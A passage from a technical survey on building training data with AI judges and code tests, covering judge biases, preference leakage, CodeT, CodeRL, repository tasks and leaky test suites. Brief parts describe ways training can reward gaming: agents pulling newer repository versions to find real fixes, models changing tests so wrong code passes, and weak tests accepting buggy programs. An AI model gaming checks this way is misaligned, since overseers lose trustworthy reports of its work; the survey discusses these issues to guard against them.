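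Cui and colleagues tested whether scoring aspects separately helped by training reward models on each kind of grade, mixed with the same human-labelled datasets. On four sets of human preferences, the model trained with aspect scores agreed with the human choice 71.0% of the time on average, compared with 69.9% for the model trained with overall grades. The difference was largest on a set of questions answered with web search, at 65.2% against 62.0%. GPT-4 gave its aspect scores with all four answers in view and its overall grades one answer at a time, so the gain could come from separating the aspects or from seeing the answers together.

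Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people by having three students judge 400 pairs as a win, tie or loss. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time on average, while two students agreed with each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. Random verdicts would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 matched the students' majority verdict in 68.6% of cases. On this evidence, GPT-4 agreed with the students at least as often as another student would have, though GPT-4 and the students could still make the same mistakes.

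### Judges that write their own criteria

UltraFeedback uses the same four aspects to judge a poem and a proof. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a generalist reward model that writes criteria suited to the prompt, criticises each answer against them, and then scores the answers.

DeepSeek trained this judge partly by rejection sampling. The judge wrote several evaluations of answers whose correct ranking was known, and the researchers discarded evaluations that reached the wrong ranking. They also dropped cases the judge always got right, since it would learn little from them. They then trained the judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for ranking the answers correctly. Developers can run the trained judge many times on the same answers and add up the scores. Each run may use different criteria, so the total reflects more considerations than a single run does. A small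 extra model can filter out poor runs.

Repeated sampling helped DeepSeek's judge but hurt PaLM 2. The most likely reason is that only DeepSeek's judge had been trained to write evaluations that end in the right verdict. J1, a judge that Meta published in 2025, uses the same kind of training to reduce order bias. One version earned a reward only if it chose the right answer in both orders. Other developers write the criteria for each prompt in advance, as a rubric.

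### Length and other surface features

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, tested judges on answers to scientific questions, where every answer included references. The answers came from two datasets with expert preferences, SciArena (12,249 pairs) and ResearchQA (169 pairs). Three of the judges were general models (Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3), and the fourth, Skywork-Critic, was trained specifically to judge. Each judged every pair in both orders.

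A statistical model then estimated how much each feature of an answer changed its chance of winning, with the other features held fixed. The figures below give that change in percentage points for a one-standard-deviation difference in the feature. "None clear" marks an effect that could be due to chance.

| | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer (ResearchQA) | +21.4 | +9.1 | +11.2 | +5.9 | none clear |
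| More varied citations (SciArena) | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations in total (SciArena) | −3.5 | −2.1 | none clear | none clear | −12.8 |

On ResearchQA, the experts favoured long answers more than any judge did. On SciArena, the experts had no clear preference about length, while Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers. Researchers usually describe a preference for long answers as a fault of judges, but whether a judge overvalues length depends on how much people value length in that kind of answer.

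Hou and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. Adding a sentence to counteract length bias left at least 97% of verdicts unchanged. Asking for step-by-step reasoning left at least 84% unchanged, and there is no evidence that the changed verdicts moved closer to the experts'. Training seems to do more than prompting, since Skywork showed little or no length bias on either dataset. But Skywork also penalised additional citations almost four times as heavily as people did, so a developer who chose it to avoid length bias would have introduced a bias against citations. Song also lists length normalisation, which adjusts a verdict for the difference in length, as a remedy, but on ResearchQA the experts wanted the extra length that this would have discounted.

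All these tests check for biases that somebody already suspected. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, searched for unknown ones. They assembled 27,734 pairs of answers with human verdicts, excluding prompts that have one correct answer, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge every pair. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and trained a small network to break the difference between two answers into 32 features. A language model then described each feature in words. Eighteen of the descriptions also fit pairs not used to write them.

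One of these features, which all three judges favoured and people disfavoured, was a focus on concrete structures and measurable processes rather than flexibility and uncertainty. Claude and GPT-5.1 also favoured answers that fulfil a harmful request instead of refusing it less than people did, by about six points.

On this general collection, judges and people agreed roughly 70% of the time. Wedgwood and colleagues then turned to legal and academic advice from Reddit, where users' votes supply the human preferences, and agreement with GPT-5.1 fell to about 30%. This is below the 50% expected by chance, so reversing every verdict would have predicted the users' preferences better. On academic life, users preferred short, informal replies, and on legal questions they preferred advice that urged them to act for themselves. GPT-5.1 favoured long, formal replies and caution. Upvotes don't measure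 the quality of legal advice, and GPT-5.1 may have been right to disagree in some cases. But a developer could not use its labels to train a policy to suit these users.

### Preference for the judge's own text

In the same study, GPT-5.1 preferred answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. That is a large bias if a developer uses one company's model to choose between answers from that company's models and a competitor's.

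Part of the gap may instead come from disagreement over harmful requests. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer and people did not, one answer fulfilled a harmful request and the other refused it, and GPT-5.1 and people disagree on such requests anyway. A judge can also favour answers from related models without recognising their origin, because developers trained the models towards similar qualities. The effect on preference data is much the same, since the policy learns to resemble the judge's family.

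In 2025, Li and colleagues described a less visible form of self-preference, which they called preference leakage. A developer trains one model on data generated by another, then evaluates the trained model with a judge related to the generator. The judge may be the generator itself, a model trained on the generator's output or a member of the same model family. It tends to favour the trained model even though it wrote none of the text it is judging.

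In UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter policy on GPT-4's labels, then also used GPT-4 to compare the policy with older OpenAI models. They checked 266 of these comparisons against judgments from people and from Claude 3 Sonnet, another company's model. The policy's average win rate was 67.3% with GPT-4 as judge, 64.3% with people and 76.1% with Claude.

GPT-4 looks almost unbiased on average across the three test sets, but the results differ between sets. On one, the policy's win rate was 61.0% when GPT-4 judged and 46.3% when people did. On another, GPT-4 underestimated the policy's win rate, putting it at 57.1% compared with 68.1% from people. The policy's opponents were also OpenAI models, so leakage in favour of the policy may have been partly cancelled out by GPT-4's preference for models from its own family.

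The standard remedy, which Song also recommends, is to use a judge from a different family than the models it judges. This removes the most obvious source of bias, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. In this test, the outside judge's verdicts were further from people's than GPT-4's were. Developers who change judges for this reason still need a sample of human verdicts to check the new judge against.

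### Errors of fact

A judge that can't work out the right answer has to rely on how an answer looks. Cui and colleagues found that, among the 266 comparisons, GPT-4 and people disagreed most on coding, mathematics and logic, where GPT-4 gave fewer ties and more losses for the policy. An expert established the correct answer to each of these questions, and the researchers counted a tie whenever both models were right or both were wrong. By this standard, 26.3% of the comparisons were ties, close to the people's verdicts, so GPT-4 had often picked a winner when neither model was more correct.

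GPT-4 is an old model, and current models are far better at mathematics. But better reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem of checking references, because a judge without access to the sources often can't know whether a citation is genuine. In each ResearchQA pair, Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer and left its text unchanged. They changed years to impossible future ones or wrong past ones, scrambled the words in titles, or swapped web addresses between references.

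The first three changes made all four judges less likely to choose the altered answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. But every judge penalised a wrong past year more than a future year, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. A judge that was checking dates would do the opposite, because a future publication year is obviously impossible. Swapping the web addresses, which sends readers to the wrong papers, made the judges only 2.0 to 4.0 points less likely to choose an answer, and two of the four showed no reliable reaction.

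An answer's chance of winning with the human experts fell by 10.1 points for each standard deviation increase in mismatch between its in-text citations and its reference list. None of the model judges penalized this mismatch comparably, even though it is visible without opening the sources.

Unlike the judges, the experts could open the cited papers. Hou and colleagues propose giving judges the same access through external tools, but they did not test how much of the gap this would close. Where reference answers exist, giving them to the judge takes less work. Cui and colleagues used datasets with reference answers for their honesty scores so that the judge could compare a model's stated confidence with whether its answer was right. When a program can check correctness, developers can use it for that part of the verdict and use the judge for the rest.

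### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judges on proposals for AI safety research, where no program can determine which proposal is better. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write several proposals for each research question. Four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussion, researchers in one pair agreed with those in the other only 53% of the time. Afterward, they agreed 68% of the time, counting only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Some of the original disagreement was about whether a technique would work, and some arose because one person had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated human agreement on these at 77%. For 50 of these pairs, another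 researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement was 83%.

The best judge, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the strongest models at general agentic work. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ±10 points, so the test can't rank the models, and even 60% is hard to distinguish from chance. But 60% is clearly below the researchers' figure, on pairs selected because people found them relatively easy. A judge's preference for its own text can't explain the low scores, since Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair.

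Fable 5 reached a higher accuracy, 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it, even though a proposal with a direct answer may not be worth a year's work. If a developer used a judge with 60% accuracy to label same-question pairs, two in five labels would be wrong by the researchers' standard. Discussion and a filter for confidence improved the human labels and might also help judges, but the researchers tested them only on people.

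### Several judges

A developer who distrusts one judge can use many. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time, and with five it is right 84% of the time. Judges trained on similar data don't err independently. Suppose each judge's score has an error of variance v, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The average of K judges then has an error variance of

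v · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/K ).

With ρ = 0.5, ten judges cut the variance to 55% of v, and adding more can't bring it below 50%. Replacing some judges with less similar ones would reduce the variance more than adding copies, which is why Song recommends pools of different models. In another approach, the judges debate before giving a verdict.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, compared ways of combining ten judges that each scored one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or conciseness. On 2,000 examples from UltraFeedback, they measured how much of the variation in a target score each method explained. The best single judge explained 35%, the plain average of all ten 50%, and a small neural network trained to combine them 58%. A linear formula fitted to the average or to the best single judge explained at most 54%, so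 much of the network's advantage over the plain average came from adjusting the scale.

The single judges were at a disadvantage because each scored only one quality, while the target reflected overall preference. The target also came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, with one chosen at random for each example. When Sprejer and colleagues used the average of all 14 characters as the target, the best learned combination explained about 70% of the variation. Much of the judges' apparent error was therefore disagreement between the characters. Whether the same combination would predict real people's preferences is unknown.

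When the researchers distorted the judges' scales, for instance by making them too generous, the plain average lost up to 40% of its explanatory power, while the learned combinations stayed fairly stable. This matters less for preference pairs, because a judge that is equally generous to both answers doesn't change which one is preferred.

A learned combination of judges can make a rarely needed judge look dispensable. The judges for truthfulness, instruction-following and clarity were among those that contributed most to the predictions, and the harmlessness judge was among those that contributed least. Most prompts in an ordinary dataset give a model no opportunity to do harm, so a harmlessness score rarely helps predict which answer someone prefers. A developer who removed that judge to save money would lose almost no measured accuracy and would notice the difference only on the few prompts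 where a harmful answer is possible.

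## Running code against tests

When an answer is a program, a developer can run it on an input with a known output and check whether the result matches. This replaces a judge's opinion with an observation, but only for the tested inputs, so most of the work in execution feedback goes into the tests.

### From four programs to three pairs

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the policy writes four programs. Program A sorts the list and takes the middle number, or the average of the two middle numbers if the length is even. Program B does the same, except that it takes the upper of the two middle numbers if the length is even. Program C handles even lengths properly but doesn't sort. Program D removes the smallest and largest numbers until exactly one is left, so it runs forever if the length is even.

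A script extracts the code from each answer, since models often surround it with explanation, and checks that it compiles. It then runs every program on every test inside a container, an isolated environment that keeps faulty code from affecting the rest of the machine. A time limit stops program D when it gets stuck. The script records the results in a table.

| Input | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 1, 3, 2 |
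|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Program A | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Program B | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Program C | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Program D | pass | pass | pass | timeout | timeout |

A program usually counts as correct only if it passes every test. Program A is therefore the chosen answer in three preference pairs, with B, C and D as the rejected ones. A can also serve as a demonstration.

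The first two tests don't distinguish the programs, because all four pass them. If the developer had only those two tests, they would get no pairs, and three faulty programs would enter the demonstration data. Counting passed tests wouldn't rank the failing programs either, since B, C and D each pass three.

### Where the tests come from

Some datasets include tests. APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from coding websites, has about 21 per problem, while MBPP, a collection of simpler problems, has three, according to Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *CodeRL*. If a dataset has reference solutions but too few tests, a model can write new inputs and the developer can run the solutions on them to get the expected outputs. This keeps the model from miscalculating outputs, but any mistake in a reference solution carries over to the tests.

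Without a reference solution, a model has to write both the input and the expected output. It might wrongly write that the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2. Program A would fail this test, and a program that always takes the lower middle number would pass. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, call a test toxic if some generated program passes it but the correct solution doesn't.

A developer who has a reference solution can easily screen the tests by running them on it and discarding any that it fails. Without a reference solution, the developer can only check how well the programs and tests agree with each other.

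### Agreement between programs and tests

CodeT scores programs by how well they agree with each other and with model-written tests. A model writes 100 programs for a problem and, in separate calls, up to 500 tests. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, then picks a program from the group with the highest score.

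In Chen and colleagues' example, the task is to square a number. Two programs pass the same three tests and a third program passes four, so the groups score 6 (2 × 3) and 4 (1 × 4), and the pair ranks higher despite passing fewer tests. The method assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently and that wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways. Correct programs behave alike, so they should form a large group.

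One problem asks whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. For this problem, 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, while another 30 programs mishandled numbers equal to the threshold but passed 226 tests. Counting tests alone would have selected the wrong group. Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they passed selects the correct group, with a score of 13,298 against 6,780.

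The median table shows how the method can fail. Program A is alone in its group and passes five tests, so it scores 1 × 5 = 5. Programs B and D pass the same three tests and score 2 × 3 = 6, so CodeT would choose one of them. CodeT counts them as agreeing even though, on a list of four numbers, B returns a wrong answer and D returns nothing.

A larger sample would usually contain more than one correct program, but shared mistakes also occur in large samples. One problem required a sort order that depends on the "sum( first index value, last index value)". Four programs added up the whole list and three correctly added only the first and last values, so the incorrect group ranked first. On 53 of 164 problems, the weakest of three OpenAI models generated a correct program, but it was not in the top-ranked group. Chen and colleagues attribute about 20% of these cases to causes such as ambiguous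 descriptions and missing import statements, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the problem.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, the strongest of the OpenAI models solved 47.0% when one of its programs was chosen at random and 65.8% when CodeT chose. At least one of its 100 programs was correct for 92.1% of the problems, so CodeT passed over a correct program on about a quarter of them. On competition problems, where few of the programs were correct, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

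CodeT's results depended heavily on the quality of the tests. InCoder, a weaker model, reached 34.4% on MBPP when CodeT used InCoder's own tests and 50.3% when it used tests from the strongest OpenAI model. A developer can therefore label a small policy's programs more reliably by having a larger model write the tests.

Chen and colleagues used this method to select final answers, but developers can also use the same groups to screen tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the agreement between programs and tests to decide which generated tests to discard. The compute needed to generate tests limits their number. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) ran CodeT for comparison with up to 500 tests per problem on an extended version of HumanEval but only 100 on LiveCodeBench, where tests take more compute to generate because the problems are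 longer.

### From CodeRL to Llama 3

CodeRL, which Le and colleagues at Salesforce published in 2022, used test results directly as rewards for reinforcement learning. A program earned −1.0 if it didn't compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed any test, and +1.0 if it passed them all. CodeRL then subtracted the reward of a baseline program, which the model wrote by always picking the most likely next token. If the baseline didn't compile, a program that merely failed a test scored −0.3 − (−1.0) = +0.7, so the model could learn from imperfect programs that improved on the baseline.

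A single reward for a whole program doesn't show which part was wrong. Le and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the critic, to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have, and used its token-by-token predictions to weight the reward. Their 770-million-parameter model solved 2.69% of the APPS test problems on the first attempt, compared with 1.82% for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. These scores are low by current standards, but the basic method is still used.

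CodeRL depended on problems and tests that people had already collected. Two years later, Meta had its own models write both. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training the largest Llama 3 model on its own generated code didn't help and could make it worse, so the developers ran the code as an independent check on whether it was correct.

Llama 3's developers showed a model random snippets of code and asked for programming problems inspired by them, which gave a wide range of topics. Llama 3 then wrote a solution. A parser and a linter (a tool that finds suspicious code without running it) checked the solution for errors such as uninitialised variables. The model also wrote unit tests, which ran with the solution in a container. If anything failed, the model received the error message and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction.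 The developers kept only the conversations that passed every check, about a million in total, and used them as demonstrations.

After a failed test, the model was allowed to change either the solution or the test. This is sensible if the test was wrong, but it also means that incorrect code can pass if the test contains a matching mistake. Passing shows that the code and the tests agree, but nothing outside the model's own output confirms that either is correct.

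Many coding answers can't be run, such as pseudocode or an edit to a few lines. Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to score these answers, with one point for correctness and one for style, and kept only those that earned both. Benchmark scores fell at first because the filter removed too many of the difficult prompts. Meta then revised the answers to the hardest prompts until those answers passed.

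### Whole repositories

Professional programmers usually change existing projects, or repositories, rather than write isolated functions, and a fix in one file can break another. Developers of 2026 datasets therefore build tasks from real changes that programmers made. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) lists the parts of such a task: a problem description, the repository before the fix, the tests, and the real fix as a reference.

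The policy works on the task as an agent. It searches files, edits them, runs commands and reads the results. The record of these steps, called a trajectory, replaces the single answer.

The real fix can also be used to check the tests. In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran code from before and after merged pull requests, which are changes that a project's maintainers accepted, and kept only those that made tests pass without breaking any that had passed before. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same check. At least one test has to fail before the change and pass after it, because a test that already passes can't show that an agent has fixed anything. Developers call such tests fail-to-pass. Pass-to-pass tests, which succeed both times, detect damage to other features.

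The difficult part is getting old code to run, because every project needs its own libraries and compilers, often in particular versions, and installing them by hand takes a lot of work. Beam's developers had agents install them and package each result as a container image. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) automated the process across 20 programming languages and produced 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories. *daVinci-Env* (2026) covers 45,300 tasks from 12,800 repositories.

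A repository's history can also let an agent look up the real fix, so SWE-HERO deletes every commit, or saved version, made after the starting point. Similarly, daVinci-Env discarded trajectories in which the agent ran "git pull", which downloads newer versions.

To collect demonstrations, the daVinci-Env project had a model attempt each task four times and kept the successful trajectories only if one or two attempts had succeeded. If a model solves a task with probability s, the chance of this is

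4s(1 − s)³ + 6s²(1 − s)².

The rule has a 63% chance of keeping a task the model solves half the time and a 5% chance of keeping one it solves 90% of the time. It removes most easy tasks, but it also removes every task on which all four attempts fail. *FailForge* (2026) tries to recover the tasks that failed every attempt by diagnosing what went wrong across the attempts, deriving a procedure from the diagnosis, and using that procedure to generate a new trajectory that passes the tests.

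Other developers combine the two main uses of these verdicts. In *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the model first trains on trajectories that pass the tests, as demonstrations to prepare it for reinforcement learning. *ProgramGym* (2026) uses whole programs rather than single changes. It starts from 30,459 candidate repositories and has agents reproduce a program, with the compiled original as the reference.

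These projects mostly use test results to select demonstrations or to supply rewards. A passing and a failing trajectory could also form a preference pair, but each may contain hundreds of steps, and the label wouldn't show which steps caused the failure. Short programs have the same problem to a lesser degree.

### A label for every function

If a program contains four functions and only the last one is wrong, DPO treats the whole program as rejected and makes the three good functions less likely too. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) label each function separately. Their method, STEP-KTODER, extends KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad.

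The researchers started with problems from two collections of programming problems, APPS and TACO, that came with a reference solution. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote each solution as several functions, and the researchers kept the rewrite only if it still passed the original tests. This left 5,018 problems. The success rate was 89% on APPS but 44% on TACO, and none of the hardest problems remained, so the training data lean towards easier tasks.

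The same Qwen model then wrote four to six small inputs for each function, including edge cases such as an empty list. Nechnech and colleagues ran the reference functions on these inputs to get the expected outputs. They discarded tests that failed on the reference, never called the function, or would pass whatever the function returned. At least one test survived for 83.2% of the testable functions. To see whether the tests could detect mistakes, they made 27,958 small changes to the reference functions, such as replacing a "less than" with a "greater than". The tests caught 92.6% of these changes.

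Next, they removed the code from the functions, leaving only their names, inputs and descriptions, and had the policy fill it in eight times per task. They labelled each complete program by running the original tests. To label a single function, they inserted it into the reference program and ran that function's own tests, so that a mistake elsewhere couldn't affect the result. For each task they kept at most one passing and one failing program. Preparing the data for one policy took about 78 hours of GPU time, more than half of it for writing tests.

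Training adds a second term to the KTO loss. This term uses the log-ratio from DPO, computed only over the tokens of each labelled function. Minimizing the loss pushes the log-ratio up for functions that passed and down for functions that failed.

The function labels seem to locate the faults. Among failing programs that contained both good and bad functions, replacing the bad ones with the reference versions repaired 74.9%. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing good ones repaired 1.2%.

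A program's label sometimes conflicts with the labels for its functions. One program for scheduling tasks passed the dataset's tests even though one of its functions gave wrong results in a case those tests never reached. When Nechnech and colleagues left such conflicts out of training, most of the benefit disappeared, probably because the remaining function labels mostly repeated the program label.

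The table below gives the share of problems each model solved on the two hardest benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench Hard, before this training | 5.4% | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| with DPO | 5.4% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| with KTO | 6.1% | 11.5% | 12.2% |
| with STEP-KTODER | 6.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, before this training | 5.2% | 10.0% | 12.7% |
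| with DPO | 5.6% | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| with KTO | 5.2% | 11.6% | 12.7% |
| with STEP-KTODER | 5.6% | 12.7% | 13.1% |

Nechnech and colleagues report relative improvements over KTO of 4.9% to 11.5% on BigCodeBench Hard and 3.2% to 9.5% on LiveCodeBench. The absolute gains are 0.6 to 1.3 points and 0.4 to 1.1 points, respectively. BigCodeBench Hard has 148 problems, so the largest gain on it is two more solved problems and the other two gains are one each.

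Such differences could easily be luck in a single run. The researchers repeated the 3-billion-parameter model's training with three random seeds, and STEP-KTODER beat KTO on both benchmarks every time. It averaged 12.8% against KTO's 11.3% on one and 12.3% against 10.9% on the other. On the five other benchmarks, the averages differed by at most 0.2 points. The evidence supports a small, repeatable benefit on hard problems for this one model.

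### A judge in place of the tests

Nechnech and colleagues also tested whether a judge could supply the function labels without running the code. They gave GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, each function's code and tests and asked it whether the function would pass. They then retrained the 3-billion-parameter policy with these labels in place of the execution results.

Its score on BigCodeBench Hard fell from 12.8% to 9.5%, or five fewer solved problems, and its score on LiveCodeBench fell from 12.7% to 11.2%. Both scores are below those of plain KTO, which uses no function labels, and the BigCodeBench Hard score is also below that of the model before training.

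GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts matched the execution results on 73.2% of functions. It correctly classified 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones, reporting problems in nearly half of the functions that worked.

Passing functions outnumber failing ones by about 2.5 to 1 in the training data, so these errors add up. If the judge's error rates were the same on that data, about 56% of the functions it labelled as failing would actually be correct. Training would then discourage correct code more often than incorrect code. Only about 4% of the functions the judge labelled as passing would be incorrect, but it would label too few as passing.

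A larger judge would probably make fewer such mistakes. In this experiment, though, the tests already existed, and running them takes very little compute. Judges are more useful where a program can't run or nobody has written a test.

### Instructions that code can check

Code can also test whether a response follows some instructions about ordinary text. If a user asks about the OET, an English exam, and wants an answer of fewer than 20 characters, one line of Python can check that "Yes." complies and "Yes, I'm familiar with OET." doesn't. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025) built AutoIF on this idea in *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, and Yang and colleagues used the same approach for Qwen2.

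AutoIF starts with a few dozen hand-written instructions, such as "Use no words containing the letter 'E'", and a model writes many more. For each instruction, the model also writes several checking functions and test cases. Each test case pairs a sample answer with a true-or-false label for whether it follows the instruction.

Either the functions or the test cases could be wrong, so Dong and colleagues use each to check the other. They keep a function only if it gives the expected verdict on more than half of the test cases, and a test case only if more than half of the functions agree with it. The model then translates each surviving function back into an instruction without seeing the original. A separate language model compares this instruction with the original, and the researchers drop the original if the two contradict each other, which happened about 15% of the time.

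Next, they attach each instruction to real user questions and sample eight answers per question. Answers that satisfy more than half of the functions can be used as the chosen answer in a pair, and those that satisfy none can be used as the rejected one. A model also scores how well each answer addresses the question, because some combinations of instruction and question make no sense, such as a request for a two-word news article. Using Qwen2-72B for all these steps, they obtained about 10,000 demonstrations and 4,000 pairs from 123,000 candidates.

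Dong and colleagues tested the method on IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts with checkable instructions, and on FollowBench, which includes open-ended instructions that need a model judge. The results below are for Qwen2-7B after training on demonstrations and several rounds of DPO on its own answers.

| | IFEval prompts followed in full | FollowBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.6% | 52.3% |
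| Qwen2-72B supervises, all filters | 46.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2-72B supervises, no quality filters | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4 supervises, all filters | 59.5% | 55.7% |

Without the quality filters, most of the gain disappears. As the supervisor, GPT-4 raised the IFEval score by 16 points but did slightly worse than Qwen2-72B on FollowBench. A stronger supervisor therefore helped a lot with instructions that code can check, but there is no sign that the extra benefit carried over to other instructions. Two larger models, Qwen2-72B and Llama 3 70B, supervised themselves and gained less than Qwen2-7B on IFEval but slightly more on FollowBench. For Llama 3 70B, the share of individual IFEval instructions it followed rose from 88.8% to 90.4%, and its FollowBench average rose from 60.9% to 66.5%.

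Code can count words, search for letters and compare line lengths, but it can't test whether a metaphor works, a reply sounds sympathetic or a translation is faithful. The prompt that generates new instructions therefore excludes writing style, metaphor and translation, and Dong and colleagues suggest using model judges for emotional and creative requirements.

For instructions near this boundary, a function can check something simpler than what the user wanted. One published example calls for five lines rhyming AABBA, but its checking function compares only the last character of each line and looks for the pattern AAABB. The sample poem passes because its first three lines end in commas and its last two in full stops. Another function accepts only 15 listed words as weather vocabulary, and the list doesn't include "skies" or "forecast".

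A developer can check some parts of an instruction with code and others with a model judge. *VISA* (2026), a system that generates instructions about images, uses code to check word counts, required keywords and output format, and model judges to check constraints on meaning or on what the image shows. When an answer fails, the system uses the separate verdicts to choose a repair. It edits the answer if the fault is superficial, and rewrites the instruction if it doesn't suit the image.

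## When tests give the wrong verdict

A false pass occurs when an incorrect program passes the tests, as programs B, C and D do when the developer has only the first two median tests. A false fail occurs when a correct program fails the tests, as program A does when a test lists the wrong median.

### What wrong verdicts do to pairs

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs, of which 300 are correct, and 95% of the correct programs and 15% of the wrong ones pass the tests. Then 285 correct programs and 105 wrong ones pass, so 73% of the passing programs are correct. Of the 610 that fail, 595 (98%) are wrong. If the developer pairs a random passing program with a random failing one and prefers the one that passed, about 71% of the pairs will rank a correct program above a wrong one. In about 26% both programs will be wrong, in about 2% both will be correct, and in just under 1% the wrong program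 will be ranked above the correct one.

| Chosen program | Rejected program | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | 71% |
| wrong | wrong | 26% |
| right | right | 2% |
| wrong | right | 0.7% |

Reversed pairs are rare because they require both a false pass and a false fail. Pairs of two wrong programs are far more common. In these pairs, the tests miss the chosen program's bug but catch the rejected program's bug, so training favours bugs that the tests miss. Demonstration data are affected more directly, since 27% of the programs that the policy imitates would be wrong.

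As with final-answer checks, a pass is weaker evidence of correctness on hard problems. If 5% of the programs are right and the tests are as accurate as on easier problems, a quarter of the passing programs are right. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of reinforcement learning with unreliable rewards, predicts that test coverage will also get worse as problems get harder, which would lower that share further.

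### How weak common test suites are

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) showed how many wrong programs the popular benchmark HumanEval accepted. HumanEval had fewer than ten tests per problem on average. The EvalPlus tool had ChatGPT write difficult inputs, then automatically altered them, for example by adding one to a number or removing an item from a list. A reference solution supplied the expected outputs. The new tests raised the average to 764 per problem.

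One problem is to list the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. It passed all the original tests but failed an added one. Across 26 models, the largest drop in measured success rate from the added tests was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had. The added tests also moved two open models above ChatGPT, though they had scored no better than it on the original tests.

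EvalPlus adds about 105 tests per problem to MBPP's original three. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled programs from a small Qwen model and found that 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. But a program that fails the extra tests isn't always wrong. Zhang later trained the model with the original tests as the reward and audited all 2,821 programs that earned a reward but failed the extra tests. Only 48% were verifiably wrong. In most of the other cases, the extra tests rejected acceptable code, used an input the task didn't allow, assumed a different convention or timed out.

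Tests for whole repositories also miss errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated search found a change that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

### Tests written to catch nearly right programs

Extra tests add little if they all catch the same mistakes. RobustTests, which Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, therefore uses faulty programs to generate new tests. A language model writes faulty programs for a problem, and the researchers keep those that pass some but not all of the existing tests. The model then sees these programs and writes tests that the reference solution should pass and at least one of the faulty programs should fail.

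For one problem, about recovering the edge lengths of a tree from sums of distances, the researchers had 177 existing tests and 12 faulty programs. The model wrote 75 new tests. A validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules, removed two of the 252 tests, and two more caught none of the faulty programs. The researchers grouped the remaining 248 by which faulty programs they caught and drew 40 from across the groups.

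Across about 3,300 problems, the validators rejected roughly 30% of the generated tests, but manual inspection found that about 10% of the accepted ones were invalid. In the tree problem, every length must be at least 1, but the validator didn't check whether the given distances allowed such lengths. It accepted an input for which the reference solution printed lengths of 0, and correct programs failed this test.

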